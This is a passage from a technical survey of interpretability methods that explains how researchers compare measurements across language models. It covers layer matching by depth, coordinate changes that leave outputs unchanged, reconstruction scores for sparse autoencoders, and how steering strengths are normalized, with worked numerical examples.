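Even two models with the same kind of layer usually differ in how many they have. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) calls a direct layer-by-layer comparison "not well defined" in that case. Researchers have several ways to choose a counterpart. Take layer 8 of a 32-layer model and look for its partner in an 80-layer model:

| Rule | Partner | Assumption |
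|---|---|---|
| Same index | Layer 8 | Each layer does about the same amount of work in both models |
| Same fraction of depth | Layer 20 | Both models spread the same work over all their layers |
| Best representational match | The layer with the most similar activations | The texts and the similarity score capture what matters |
| Functional landmark | The layer where a chosen event occurs | The event has the same role in both models |

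Wolfram and Schein (2025) carried out the largest test of these rules in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token after every layer. At each layer, they found the ten nearest neighbors of each text, meaning the other texts with the most similar activations. The similarity of two layers is the average share of these neighbors that the layers have in common. This measure works for models of different widths because it doesn't compare their coordinates directly.

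For one text about climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten neighbors. Layer 30 of Llama shared none with Llama's layer 10 but six with layer 40 of Gemma. Across all pairs of models, the layers that matched best were at roughly proportional depths.

Proportional depth is only approximate, though. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so the first match in that example pairs a layer 31 percent of the way through one model with a layer 48 percent of the way through the other. The comparison between Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral 7B, with 32, is a bigger problem. Their early layers matched almost one to one, and Llama's extra layers corresponded to a compressed middle section in Mistral. Layer 8 of Mistral would therefore match a layer near layer 8 of Llama, whereas proportional depth predicts layer 20.

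Wolfram and Schein's statistical test is good evidence that depth matters but weak evidence for any exact rule, so it does not settle whether to match layers by index or by fraction of depth. The test compares layer pairs inside a diagonal band with pairs outside it. The inside pairs were more similar for every pair of models (the largest p-value was 0.005 after allowing for dependence between neighboring layers). But the band is wide when the models differ greatly in depth. For models with 80 and 32 layers, it pairs each layer of the smaller model with 49 layers of the larger one, including both the layer with the same index and the layer at the same fraction of depth.

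*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) matched layers across five models by fractional depth alone and compared the distances between test inputs. Average agreement was about 0.64 at the last layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the network. It was at least 0.90 at the embedding, but the study discounts this because the models receive the same words. Wolfram and Schein looked for each layer's best match instead and found similar agreement at all depths. The results may differ because a fixed fraction pairs the wrong middle layers, but the studies also used different models, inputs and scores.

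Layers at the same relative depth may correspond less closely when models mix tokens in different ways. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares the transformer Pythia with Mamba and reports that features from Mamba's first seven layers tended to match those from Pythia's first three, one layer off from what proportional scaling predicts.

Pairing a layer with the most similar layer in the other model avoids these assumptions, but the match depends on the texts used. When Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version, the late layers were similar on web text and much less similar on instructions. Picking the best match also overstates the similarity, because the highest of 80 scores will be fairly high by luck alone. Researchers should choose the layer using one set of texts and report the similarity on another.

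*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* aligns two models' whole sequences of layers with dynamic time warping, which keeps the layers in order but allows one layer to match several. Keeping the order prevents implausible results, such as an early layer matching a late one while its neighbors match early ones. The method always returns an alignment, even for unrelated models, so its score needs to be compared with scores from shuffled layers.

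Researchers can also match layers by a functional landmark, such as the layer where massive activations first appear, which is layer 2 in Llama 2 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. A researcher who studies the effects of massive activations should probably pair those two layers, although the fraction rule would pair layer 2 of Llama with layer 2 of Qwen. The same landmark may be irrelevant to grammar or factual recall. The right rule depends on the question, and a result that holds under two or three rules is more convincing than one that holds under only one.

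### When to call a measurand undefined

A researcher can nearly always extract some vector from the second model, so the fact that code returns a value is no evidence that the measurand exists there. A better test starts from the reason for measuring it:

1. Write the measurand as an equation in the first model, and state the role that makes it worth measuring.
2. Look for a quantity with that role in a normal run of the second model.
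3. If several quantities have the role, make the description more detailed or report all of them.
4. If none does, report the measurand as undefined for that architecture, not as zero.

If the measurand is the stream that includes a layer's attention output and feeds the same layer's MLP, it is undefined in GPT-J, which has no such vector. In DeepSeek-V4, "the residual stream at layer 10" is ambiguous until the researcher chooses which role the measurand should have. It could mean the sum of the streams, which serves as the running total, the sublayer input, which is what the next sublayer reads, or the full matrix, which is everything the model carries forward for that token. In Kimi K3, no single vector both contains the plain total of all earlier outputs and feeds the next sublayer, so a measurand that needs both properties is undefined.

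The researcher can then switch to a broader measurand that exists in both models, such as the vector that the MLP reads. This requires measuring the first model again. In the example with x = (3, 3), the sequential model's reading changes from (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13), which can be compared with the parallel model's reading of (1, 1).

The test can reject any proposed counterpart if the role includes every detail of the first model, because no two architectures give a vector exactly the same role. The researcher should therefore fix the role before looking at the second model and make it no narrower than the question requires. Someone who only wants to know where attention alone would move the stream doesn't need the result to be an MLP's input, so x + Attn(N(x)) is well defined for that question in GPT-J, and (3, 4) is the right answer.

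## Which readings survive a change of internal coordinates?

Two models with the same layout can still use different coordinates at the same measurement site. Many sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so a reading that differs among them reflects the coordinates rather than the computation.

Suppose a sublayer receives the activation (3, −1) and multiplies it by the read weights (2, 5). The product is 3 × 2 + (−1) × 5 = 1. If we flip the sign of the second coordinate in all the weights that write or read it, the activation becomes (3, 1), the read weights become (2, −5), and the product is still 1. The model's output is the same, but a researcher who records the second coordinate gets 1 instead of −1.

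A gauge is a choice of internal coordinates among those that leave the model's outputs unchanged. The term comes from physics. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) drew the analogy and calculated that the freedom to choose a gauge makes about 1.3 percent of GPT-2's parameters redundant.

### Which changes does normalization allow?

To change coordinates, replace every residual stream vector x with Gx, where G is an invertible matrix. The model computes the same function if three conditions hold:

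- The embeddings and everything the sublayers write become G times their old values. The residual addition still works, because Gx + Ga = G(x + a).
- Every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WG⁻¹, so that WG⁻¹Gx = Wx.
- Normalization gives the old result in the new coordinates, N(Gx) = G N(x), after any matching change to its gains and offsets.

We can meet the conditions on reading and writing by editing the weights, so only the normalization condition limits which coordinate changes are possible. When all three conditions hold, the queries, keys, values and MLP neuron activations are exactly the same as before.

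Reordering the coordinates always works if the gains and offsets move with them, because the mean and root mean square do not depend on the order.

RMSNorm squares each coordinate before averaging, so flipping the sign of one input coordinate flips only that coordinate's sign in the output. With gains of 1, for example, it maps (3, −1) to (1.34, −0.45) and (3, 1) to (1.34, 0.45). Each coordinate can be flipped independently without changing the signs of the gains.

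LayerNorm is stricter because it subtracts the mean. With gains of 1 and no offset, it maps (3, 1) to (1, −1). Flipping the sign of the second input coordinate should flip the sign of the second output coordinate, giving (1, 1), but LayerNorm maps (3, −1) to (1, −1) again. Flipping the sign of every coordinate does work if the offset also changes sign. For example, (−3, −1) maps to (−1, 1). A LayerNorm model therefore allows any reordering of the coordinates, but the only sign flip it allows is of all coordinates at once.

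When RMSNorm's gains are unequal, rotating the stream generally doesn't rotate the output to match, because rotations mix coordinates that the gains scale differently. Suppose the gains are 2 and 0.5, so RMSNorm maps the stream (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). Rotating both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0) and (1.77, −1.06). RMSNorm would have to map the first of these to the second, but no gain can turn the zero in the second coordinate into −1.06.

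Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that the only rotations or reflections an RMSNorm model allows are reorderings of its coordinates with sign flips, provided that no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization step. In five public models, Sweeney found many pairs of coordinates with equal gains within single layers, but none with equal gains in every normalization step. Random reorderings with sign flips changed no logit by more than 0.00013 in any of seven models. In GPT-2, where LayerNorm does not allow independent sign flips, such flips changed one logit by 105.8.

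### Rotation after folding the gains

Folding RMSNorm's gains into the next weight matrices removes this obstacle, because RMSNorm then only divides a vector by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models, uses this to rotate the whole residual stream, adjusting the weights from the embedding to the unembedding to compensate.

A LayerNorm model can be rotated this way too, but the permitted rotations depend on what the engineer folds into the weights. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) leaves the subtraction of the mean in place, so it allows only rotations that preserve the direction in which all coordinates are equal. If the engineer also folds in the subtraction, as Theus and colleagues do, every rotation works. Van Nierop claims that ordinary LayerNorm transformers allow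 continuous rotations, but the derivation has no rule for transforming the gains, so the claim seems to hold only after folding.

*QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to remove outliers, the extreme values that are hard to store at low precision, so that models can run in 4-bit arithmetic. If one of a stream's 2,048 coordinates is 400 and the rest are near zero, a suitable rotation spreads that value evenly, leaving about 400/√2048 ≈ 8.8 in each coordinate. A researcher would find a massive activation in the original model but not in the rotated copy, although both models give the same answers and the two vectors have the same length.

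### The residual stream has no shared unit of length

Length survives rotation but not rescaling. Take a pre-norm model and multiply its embeddings, and the weights and biases with which each sublayer writes to the stream, by a positive constant c. If the stream at some layer is now c times its old value, then the next value is

c·x_l + c·f(N(c·x_l)) = c·x_l + c·f(N(x_l)) = c·x_(l+1)

because normalization removes c before the sublayer reads the stream. The embedding starts at c·x_0, so every later stream vector is also c times longer. The final normalization removes c again, and the logits stay the same.

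This derivation ignores ε, but multiplying ε by c² makes the result exact. Some models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so scaling the embeddings by c also multiplies the logits by c. Dividing the final normalization's gain and any offset by c corrects this.

Scaling model A's internal coordinates by c = 225 produces a copy that makes the same predictions, but a projection of 4 in model A becomes 900 in the copy. The absolute size of a projection therefore has no shared unit across models, and the difference between 4 and 900 isn't evidence that the two models compute different functions.

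An engineer can also rescale the stream by a factor c in OLMo 2, whose sublayers read the stream without normalizing it first, by dividing the read weights by c and multiplying the output normalization gains by c. But c has to be the same for every token, because OLMo 2's MLPs can use differences in stream length between tokens. Researchers can therefore divide all readings from a model by one typical stream length, such as the median over many tokens, instead of dividing each vector by its own length. This removes the arbitrary unit and keeps the differences between tokens.

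The constant also has to be the same at every layer of an ordinary pre-norm model, so relative growth with depth survives. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows that using a different constant for each layer would require a multiplier on the residual path, which these models lack. Mazaheri built a version of Qwen3.5-9B with this multiplier, doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. No logit changed by more than 0.000014, but one measure of the final stream's sensitivity to the stream at layer 19 exactly doubled. A slightly different architecture could therefore compute the same function with a different growth curve, so growth with depth is a property of how this type of model does its computation.

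### Heads and neurons allow more changes

Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so a head allows coordinate changes that the residual stream does not. For example, the query (2, 3) and the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) give scores of 2 and 5. Multiplying the second coordinate of every key by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every query by 10 changes the query to (2, 0.3) and the keys to (1, 0) and (1, 10). The scores are still 2 and 5, but the cosine similarity between the keys falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

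Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that cosines between keys, or between queries, are not properties of the function a model computes. Rotary position encoding, which many models use to represent word order, limits the coordinate changes that leave this function intact but doesn't rule them all out. Yao and colleagues apply the argument to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two copies of a model that give identical outputs. It may still work well on the weights that developers release, and they dispute only the use of key geometry to explain its performance.

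*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that a stretch before a linear layer can change cosines while preserving the output. This holds when the linear layer reads the vector directly, but generally not in a pre-norm residual stream, where RMSNorm comes first and an uneven stretch generally changes the length it divides by. Cosines between stream vectors therefore depend less on the choice of coordinates than cosines between keys do.

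Raw gradients also depend on the choice of internal coordinates. If a model computes the product of two weight matrices, B and A, then multiplying B by a constant c and dividing A by c leaves the product unchanged but multiplies the gradient with respect to A by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that when components can be scaled independently and have nonzero gradients, suitable constants can put them in any order by raw gradient size. This applies to standard attention heads and to the neurons of gated MLPs. Multiplying each weight by its gradient cancels the constant, so weight times gradient is a safer score than the gradient alone.

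### Which readings survive?

The table covers changes to the whole residual stream of a pre-norm RMSNorm model. One component writes the vector a to the stream, and a later component reads the stream with weights r, which include the gain.

| Reading | Reordering and sign flips | Rotation after folding | Rescaling by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | No | No | No |
| Size of the largest coordinate | Yes | No | No |
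| Length of a vector (norm) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosine between two vectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read-write product, r · a | Yes | Yes | No |
| r · a divided by the stream's length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of an intervention on the logits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cosine row needs a qualification for LayerNorm models. Only the centred cosine is safe to report, because LayerNorm removes any constant added to all coordinates. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but subtracting each vector's mean gives (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), whose cosine is −1.

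An intervention has the same effect only if the researcher transforms it along with the model. If the model's internal coordinates are scaled up by a factor of 225, a steering vector of length 10 must be lengthened to 2,250 to have the same effect. Deleting a direction needs no adjustment after this rescaling, because the deletion doesn't depend on the vector's length. Yao and colleagues point out that a well-known study of refusal used one vector in both ways, adding it in some experiments and deleting its direction in others. The two kinds of experiment support slightly different claims, because only the additions depend on the vector's length.

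Interventions on single coordinates require more care under rotation. Setting coordinate 7 to zero in the original model corresponds to removing a direction spread over many coordinates in the rotated model. Setting coordinate 7 to zero in both models therefore removes different information from each.

### Coordinates hidden inside a calculation

A procedure can depend on the coordinates even when its final result is a count. Parallel analysis, for example, estimates how many meaningful components a set of activations has. The version Karasan tested shuffles each coordinate's values among the tokens, which destroys the relationships between coordinates, and then keeps the leading components with more variance than the shuffled data.

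Suppose the activations have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction. If these directions coincide with the coordinate axes, shuffling leaves the variances at about 9 and 1, so no component stands out. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has a variance of 5, so the shuffled data have variances of about 5 and 5. The component with a variance of 9 now clearly stands out, and the count rises from zero to one even though the activations have the same shape.

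Karasan used this count in a score for deciding whether a retrieved document contained the evidence needed for an answer. The test covered five models and three collections of documents. In a version that isolated the effect, changing the coordinates altered the count for 1,141 of 1,200 documents. In the full scoring procedure, a median of 26 percent of the decisions changed. Repeating the random shuffling without changing the coordinates altered none of 1,200 decisions, so the ordinary check for repeatability would not have revealed the problem. In this case, scores that don't depend on rotation were about as good at separating documents that contained the evidence from those that didn't.

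### Sweeney's relabeling experiments

The algebra predicts how researchers should transfer a tool when a model's coordinates change. Sweeney tested this by copying models, randomly reordering the copies' coordinates and flipping their signs, and recording each change. One tool was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to a task, here classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Sweeney trained the adapter on the original model, then transferred it to the altered copy in three ways.

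| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabeled model without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Correct order, signs omitted | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Correct order and signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

In Qwen, leaving out the signs eliminated the adapter's entire benefit, even though every weight went to the right coordinate. About half of the weights had the wrong sign and canceled much of the effect of the others. The TinyLlama adapter kept about a quarter of its benefit without the signs, but that test used only 200 examples.

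Sweeney also moved steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal to relabeled copies of TinyLlama. When the vectors' coordinates had the correct order and signs, the average steering effect changed by less than 0.00003. But the index numbers of each vector's ten largest coordinates overlapped by at most 0.05 out of 10 on average before and after relabeling. A list of a model's ten "refusal coordinates" would therefore usually be completely different for a copy that refuses in the same way.

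When nobody has recorded the relabeling, a researcher can recover it by running the same texts through both copies and matching the coordinates whose values correlate most strongly. The matching must ignore the sign of the correlation at first, because a flipped coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its partner. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, matching on the signed correlation recovered about half of the pairs, while matching on the absolute value recovered all of them.

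These are strong tests of the transport rules, but each compares one model with a relabeled copy of itself. The accuracy of 0.944 therefore isn't evidence that an adapter can move between separately trained models.

### What happens between naturally trained models

In Sweeney's comparisons of public models, those fine-tuned from the same base mostly kept their coordinates, with 96.2 to 100 percent matching the same index in the related model. For example, every coordinate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the same index in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only 0.2 percent did so in the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B.

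Matching coordinates did not guarantee that a tool would transfer. An adapter from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844 when copied unchanged, but an adapter from the base model raised the math model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654. Further training can leave the coordinates in place and still change how the model uses them.

Between separately pretrained models, Sweeney kept only those pairs of coordinates that matched, with the same sign, on several kinds of text, including encyclopedia articles, math problems and code. Few passed:

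| Models | Stable pairs | Share of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 of 896 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 of 1,536 | 1.0% |
| Two TinyLlama runs | 10 of 2,048 | 0.5% |

To check whether paired coordinates had similar effects, Sweeney pushed each one by eight of its own standard deviations in its own model and correlated the changes in the two models' logits. For the ten pairs with opposite signs in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, the average correlation was 0.185 with the correct signs and −0.010 without them. Pushing a random coordinate gave 0.022. The correct signs also gave a higher correlation in every opposite-sign pair from the other two comparisons.

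This is good evidence that the signs are real and not an accident of fitting, but a correlation of 0.185 is weak. On average, partner coordinates had only slightly similar effects. A one-to-one map of all the coordinates failed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, it predicted activations on new text worse than predicting the average would have. A linear regression that could mix coordinates explained about 47 percent of the variance. What these models share therefore seems to be spread across many coordinates, which is one reason to use learned stitching maps instead of matching coordinates one by one.

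### Does training make some coordinates special?

One could object that relabeled and rotated models are hypothetical because developers release only one set of weights. Training may also have given the released model's coordinates a meaning that a random rotation would destroy. Researchers call coordinates a privileged basis when something about the model or its training makes them special.

The Adam optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, gives a reason to expect this because it can favor some axes over others. Its first step is approximately the sign of each gradient coordinate, multiplied by a fixed step size. For the gradient (3, 4), this gives the direction (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps in the direction (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step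 in both cases.

Optimizers other than Adam may favor particular axes less. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that simplified versions of two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, first rotate the gradient into coordinates calculated from the gradient itself. If those coordinates rotate with the model's internal coordinates, the original axes matter less. But developers often use Adam-style updates for the embedding and unembedding matrices, so a model trained with Muon could still have special axes.

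The objection is reasonable when applied to rotations. If training concentrates a large value in one coordinate, that is a fact about the released weights, even though a rotated copy would lack it. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is a fact about the weights and the process that produced them, not about the function. Anyone generalizing from it should show that it recurs across training runs with different random initializations. The same applies to the stream's length, which depends partly on the training recipe.

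The objection is much weaker against reordering and sign flips. Sweeney shows that Adam treats a reordered and sign-flipped model exactly as it treats the original, apart from rounding. Developers also usually draw the initial weights from a random distribution that favors no coordinate or sign. A training run is therefore as likely to give a role to coordinate 7 as to give it to coordinate 203 with the opposite sign. A privileged basis can support a claim like "a few coordinates are far larger than the rest", but it can't make "coordinate 7" mean the same thing in two separate runs.

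### Invariance does not match two models

Even a reading that survives every change in the table describes only one model. Suppose the directions for sentiment and politeness in model A have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and two directions in model B also have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Neither number depends on the choice of coordinates, but B's directions could represent French text and past tense. We can't infer from the equal cosines which direction in B, if any, corresponds to sentiment in A.

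Sweeney proves that the models' outputs can't determine how their coordinates match either. Suppose a rule matches the coordinates of A and B using only the functions they compute. Flipping the sign of one coordinate throughout B leaves its function unchanged, so the rule must return the same matching. But the flip changes a sign in the correct matching, so the rule can't be right for both versions of B.

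The missing information has to come from another source, such as a shared ancestor, the weights themselves or activations on the same texts. Theus and colleagues had to fit an alignment between independently trained GPT-2 models before they could average the weights with little loss. Sweeney also aligned two models, each with 10 million parameters, that started from different random weights. Along the path between the two sets of weights, the prediction loss rose by up to 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 after matching the order of the coordinates and 0.42 after matching the signs as well. Alignment removed most of this increase, but it didn't make the coordinates fully equivalent, even in two tiny models trained on the same data.

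A fitted alignment needs its own test because the fitting procedure always returns an alignment. When Sweeney shuffled the activations so that the two models' readings no longer came from the same tokens, the procedure still paired every coordinate and gave about half the pairs a negative sign. Similarity indices such as CKA, which ignore rotation and overall scale, also return a score for any two models, whether or not their features correspond.

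## Are explained variance, recovered loss and steering strength comparable between models?

An explained variance or recovered loss of 0.95 can mean different things in different models, even when researchers use the same formula. Both measures are ratios with no unit, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's coordinates changes neither, provided that the SAE changes with them. But each ratio has a reference in its denominator, such as the spread of the activations or the loss of a deliberately damaged model, and that reference can differ between models. Steering strengths and causal effects also depend on implicit references.

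### Explained variance

An SAE rebuilds an activation x as x̂. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the squared error with the spread of the activations around their mean, x̄:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over tokens. Some researchers leave out the mean:

uncentred FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖²

A score of zero means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean (centred) or zero (uncentred). Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the SAE returns (10, 0) for both. The squared errors add up to 2. The centred denominator is also 2, so the centred score is 0, but the uncentred denominator is 202, which gives a score of 0.99.

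Papers use both versions of explained variance. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses the centred one and notes that the score can be negative, because an SAE can do worse than the mean. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses the uncentred one and follows custom in calling it explained variance, but notes that the score is the fraction of the squared norm recovered.

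One large coordinate can dominate either version. For example, the activations (100, 1), (100, −1), (−100, 1) and (−100, −1) have a mean of zero. If an SAE copies the first coordinate and always returns 0 for the second, the squared error is 4 out of a total of 40,004. The score is therefore 0.9999, although the SAE has lost the second coordinate completely.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same effect in real models. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and examined the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. Massive activations can give PC1 nearly all of the variance. Their SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, in which case

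unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent. The SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside PC1.

The correction is about 890-fold in Qwen2.5-7B but only about threefold in Gemma 2 9B, where PC1 accounts for 70 percent of the variance. If both models had SAEs with a reported score of 99.9 percent, the Gemma SAE would miss about 0.3 percent of the variance outside PC1, and the Qwen SAE would miss about 89 percent.

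Simple rules about which tokens to include don't make models comparable. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 percent. For the public Qwen-Scope dictionaries, Delisle and Tan instead removed the tokens with extreme norms, about 0.8 percent of all tokens. This reduced the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 from 92 to 220 times the total unexplained share to about 1.03 times.

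Preprocessing also matters. For one GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that this ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the normalized activations that OpenAI had trained it on. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. In Qwen2.5-7B, they tried whitening the activations before training, which evens out the variance across directions. The resulting SAE had 39 percent less error outside PC1 than a standard SAE, but 2.4 times the total error.

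The total score does measure how closely x̂ resembles x, and massive activations can matter to the model. But the score is a poor measure of how well the SAE captures everything else.

The choice of texts changes the denominator too. If the squared error is 2 and the variance is 20 on a broad mixture of texts, the score is 0.90. On film reviews alone, the variance might be 8, and the same error would give 0.75.

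A comparison of explained variance between models therefore needs to report the formula, the texts, any excluded tokens, the preprocessing and the number of active latents. It also needs to report w₁ and the score outside PC1, because readers can't infer them from the total score.

### Recovered loss

A small error in the wrong place can damage a model badly, so researchers also run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure its cross-entropy loss (CE). This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The standard score is

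recovered loss = (CE_ablated − CE_patched) / (CE_ablated − CE_clean)

CE_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, CE_patched is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and CE_ablated is the loss when something uninformative replaces it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and 0 means it increases the loss as much as the uninformative replacement does.

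Suppose a model's clean loss is 3.0, and its loss is 3.3 when a reconstruction replaces the original activation. If replacing the activation with zeros gives a loss of 13.0, the recovered-loss score is 9.7/10 = 0.97. If replacing it with the mean activation gives 6.0, the score is 2.7/3 = 0.90, even though the reconstruction is the same and still raises the loss by 0.3. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses zeros and *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean, so we can't compare their scores directly.

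Agreeing to use zeros would not fully solve the problem. If every token has the same residual stream vector, the later layers have no information about the text and make the same prediction everywhere. The loss from that prediction depends on how those layers process an input that never occurred in training. If a second model also has a clean loss of 3.0 and a patched loss of 3.3, but a loss of only 8.0 with zeros, its score is 0.94 instead of 0.97 only because zeros increase its loss less.

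One alternative is to report the increase in loss, here 0.3 per token. This avoids the ablation baseline, but per-token losses aren't directly comparable between models that split text into different tokens. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 1,000-byte passage, with a total loss of 600, but model A splits it into 250 tokens and model B into 200. The loss per token is 2.4 for A and 3.0 for B, which makes A look better even though the loss per byte is 0.6 for both.

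Likewise, a loss increase of 0.3 per token adds up to 75 over the passage for A but 60 for B, or 0.075 and 0.060 per byte. Recovered loss doesn't need this conversion because it is a ratio, so the number of tokens cancels out.

Loss per byte doesn't correct for unequal context. If a researcher cuts every text at 128 tokens, model A gets about 512 bytes and model B about 640, so B has more text to predict from. Both models should get the same passages, cut at the same character.

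Readers can recalculate a recovered-loss score under their own conventions if the paper gives all three losses, the replacement used, the scored tokens and the number of bytes. Without the three losses, readers can conclude little from comparing recovered-loss scores between models.

### SAEBench

Explained variance and recovered loss also don't reliably show which SAE has more useful latents, even within one model. SAEBench therefore has eight metrics, which cover reconstruction, how well single latents match known concepts, how well a language model can describe the latents, and how cleanly they separate different concepts. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, did slightly worse on the traditional scores but much better at separating concepts.

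The newer metrics can be noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six of the evaluations five times each on one unchanged SAE for Gemma 2 2B, varying only the random seed. The most reliable metric trains simple classifiers on a few latents and averages over 113 datasets. With five latents, its score was 0.800, and the smallest reliable difference between two single runs was 0.008. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents tied to one concept and checks that classifiers for other concepts still work. With 50 latents deleted, its score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, almost as large as the score. With 500 deleted, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

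Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. These thresholds apply to SAEs for a single model, and comparisons between models have more sources of error.

Mean squared error separated the SAEs most clearly, but it is the least suitable for comparing models. Multiplying a model's internal coordinates by 225, as in the earlier example, raises the squared error of an equally good SAE by a factor of 50,625.

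### Steering strength

To steer a model, a researcher adds a step of length s along a direction v̂, which has length 1:

x′ = x + s·v̂

There are at least four ways to choose equal steering strengths for two models. Suppose the residual stream vector has a typical length of 20 in model A and 4,500 in model B, and its projection on the sentiment direction has a standard deviation of 2 in A and 90 in B.

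| Rule for an equal dose | Step in A | Step in B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 percent of the stream's length | 2 | 450 |
| One standard deviation of the projection | 2 | 90 |
| Smallest step that changes half the answers | 3 | 300 |

The last row has to come from an experiment, and its figures are invented like the rest.

A raw coefficient is the weakest choice for comparing steering strength between models. Here the same coefficient moves A's stream by half its length and B's by 0.2 percent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a dose that steered Qwen3-8B-Base changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, while a random direction changed 12. The dose was about 2 percent of the typical difference between disease groups in Gemma. When they raised it to 55 percent, 118 answers changed, so the first experiment had hardly tested steering in Gemma. Even at the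 higher dose, the share of correct diagnoses rose by only 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

A raw coefficient also depends on the vector's length unless the researcher first scales the vector to length 1. A step of 6 requires a coefficient of 2 for a vector of length 3 but 1 for a vector of length 6. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that raw coefficients mostly followed vector length in two 8-billion-parameter models, so longer vectors would have looked more efficient for a reason unrelated to their direction. Giving all vectors the same length is not enough to compare models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this within each layer but still reports each step relative to the stream's typical length.

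*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each step to the length of the individual token's vector and claims that the resulting strength means the same thing in every layer and model. This claim is too strong, because in the table 10 percent of the stream's length is one standard deviation of sentiment in A and five in B. Scaling by token can also make the steps very uneven. If the first token has a massive activation and a length of 400, a 10 percent step moves it by 40, while a token of length 10 moves by 1.

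Wu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on scaling by length. In their Qwen3 models, an unscaled steering vector was 12 to 27 percent as long as the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. The change of units alone can't explain why the apparent growth of steerability with size disappeared, because a follow-up that kept the output measure and the 24 concepts fixed found no significant trend even with raw units at a fixed layer and strength. Their original analysis had also measured output differently, using the probability of the target word's first token. The follow-up's margins of error were too wide to show how much each choice contributed.

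The projection's standard deviation is more closely tied to the concept, because it measures how much sentiment readings normally vary. Sweeney's test of matched coordinates used this kind of unit, and the clinical study's typical difference between disease groups is similar. But the standard deviation depends on the texts used to measure it. A collection of neutral manuals would give a small standard deviation for sentiment and therefore a small dose.

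Matching steering doses by their effect on the output avoids internal units. It suits questions about side effects, such as which model loses more accuracy when steering changes half of its answers. But it can't show which model responds more strongly, because the researcher has made the responses equal. The doses are also matched only for the chosen output.

Some steering methods have no comparable coefficient. They may instead rotate the activation by an angle or move it part of the way toward a target. Researchers can still report the length of the change in the activation, ‖x′ − x‖.

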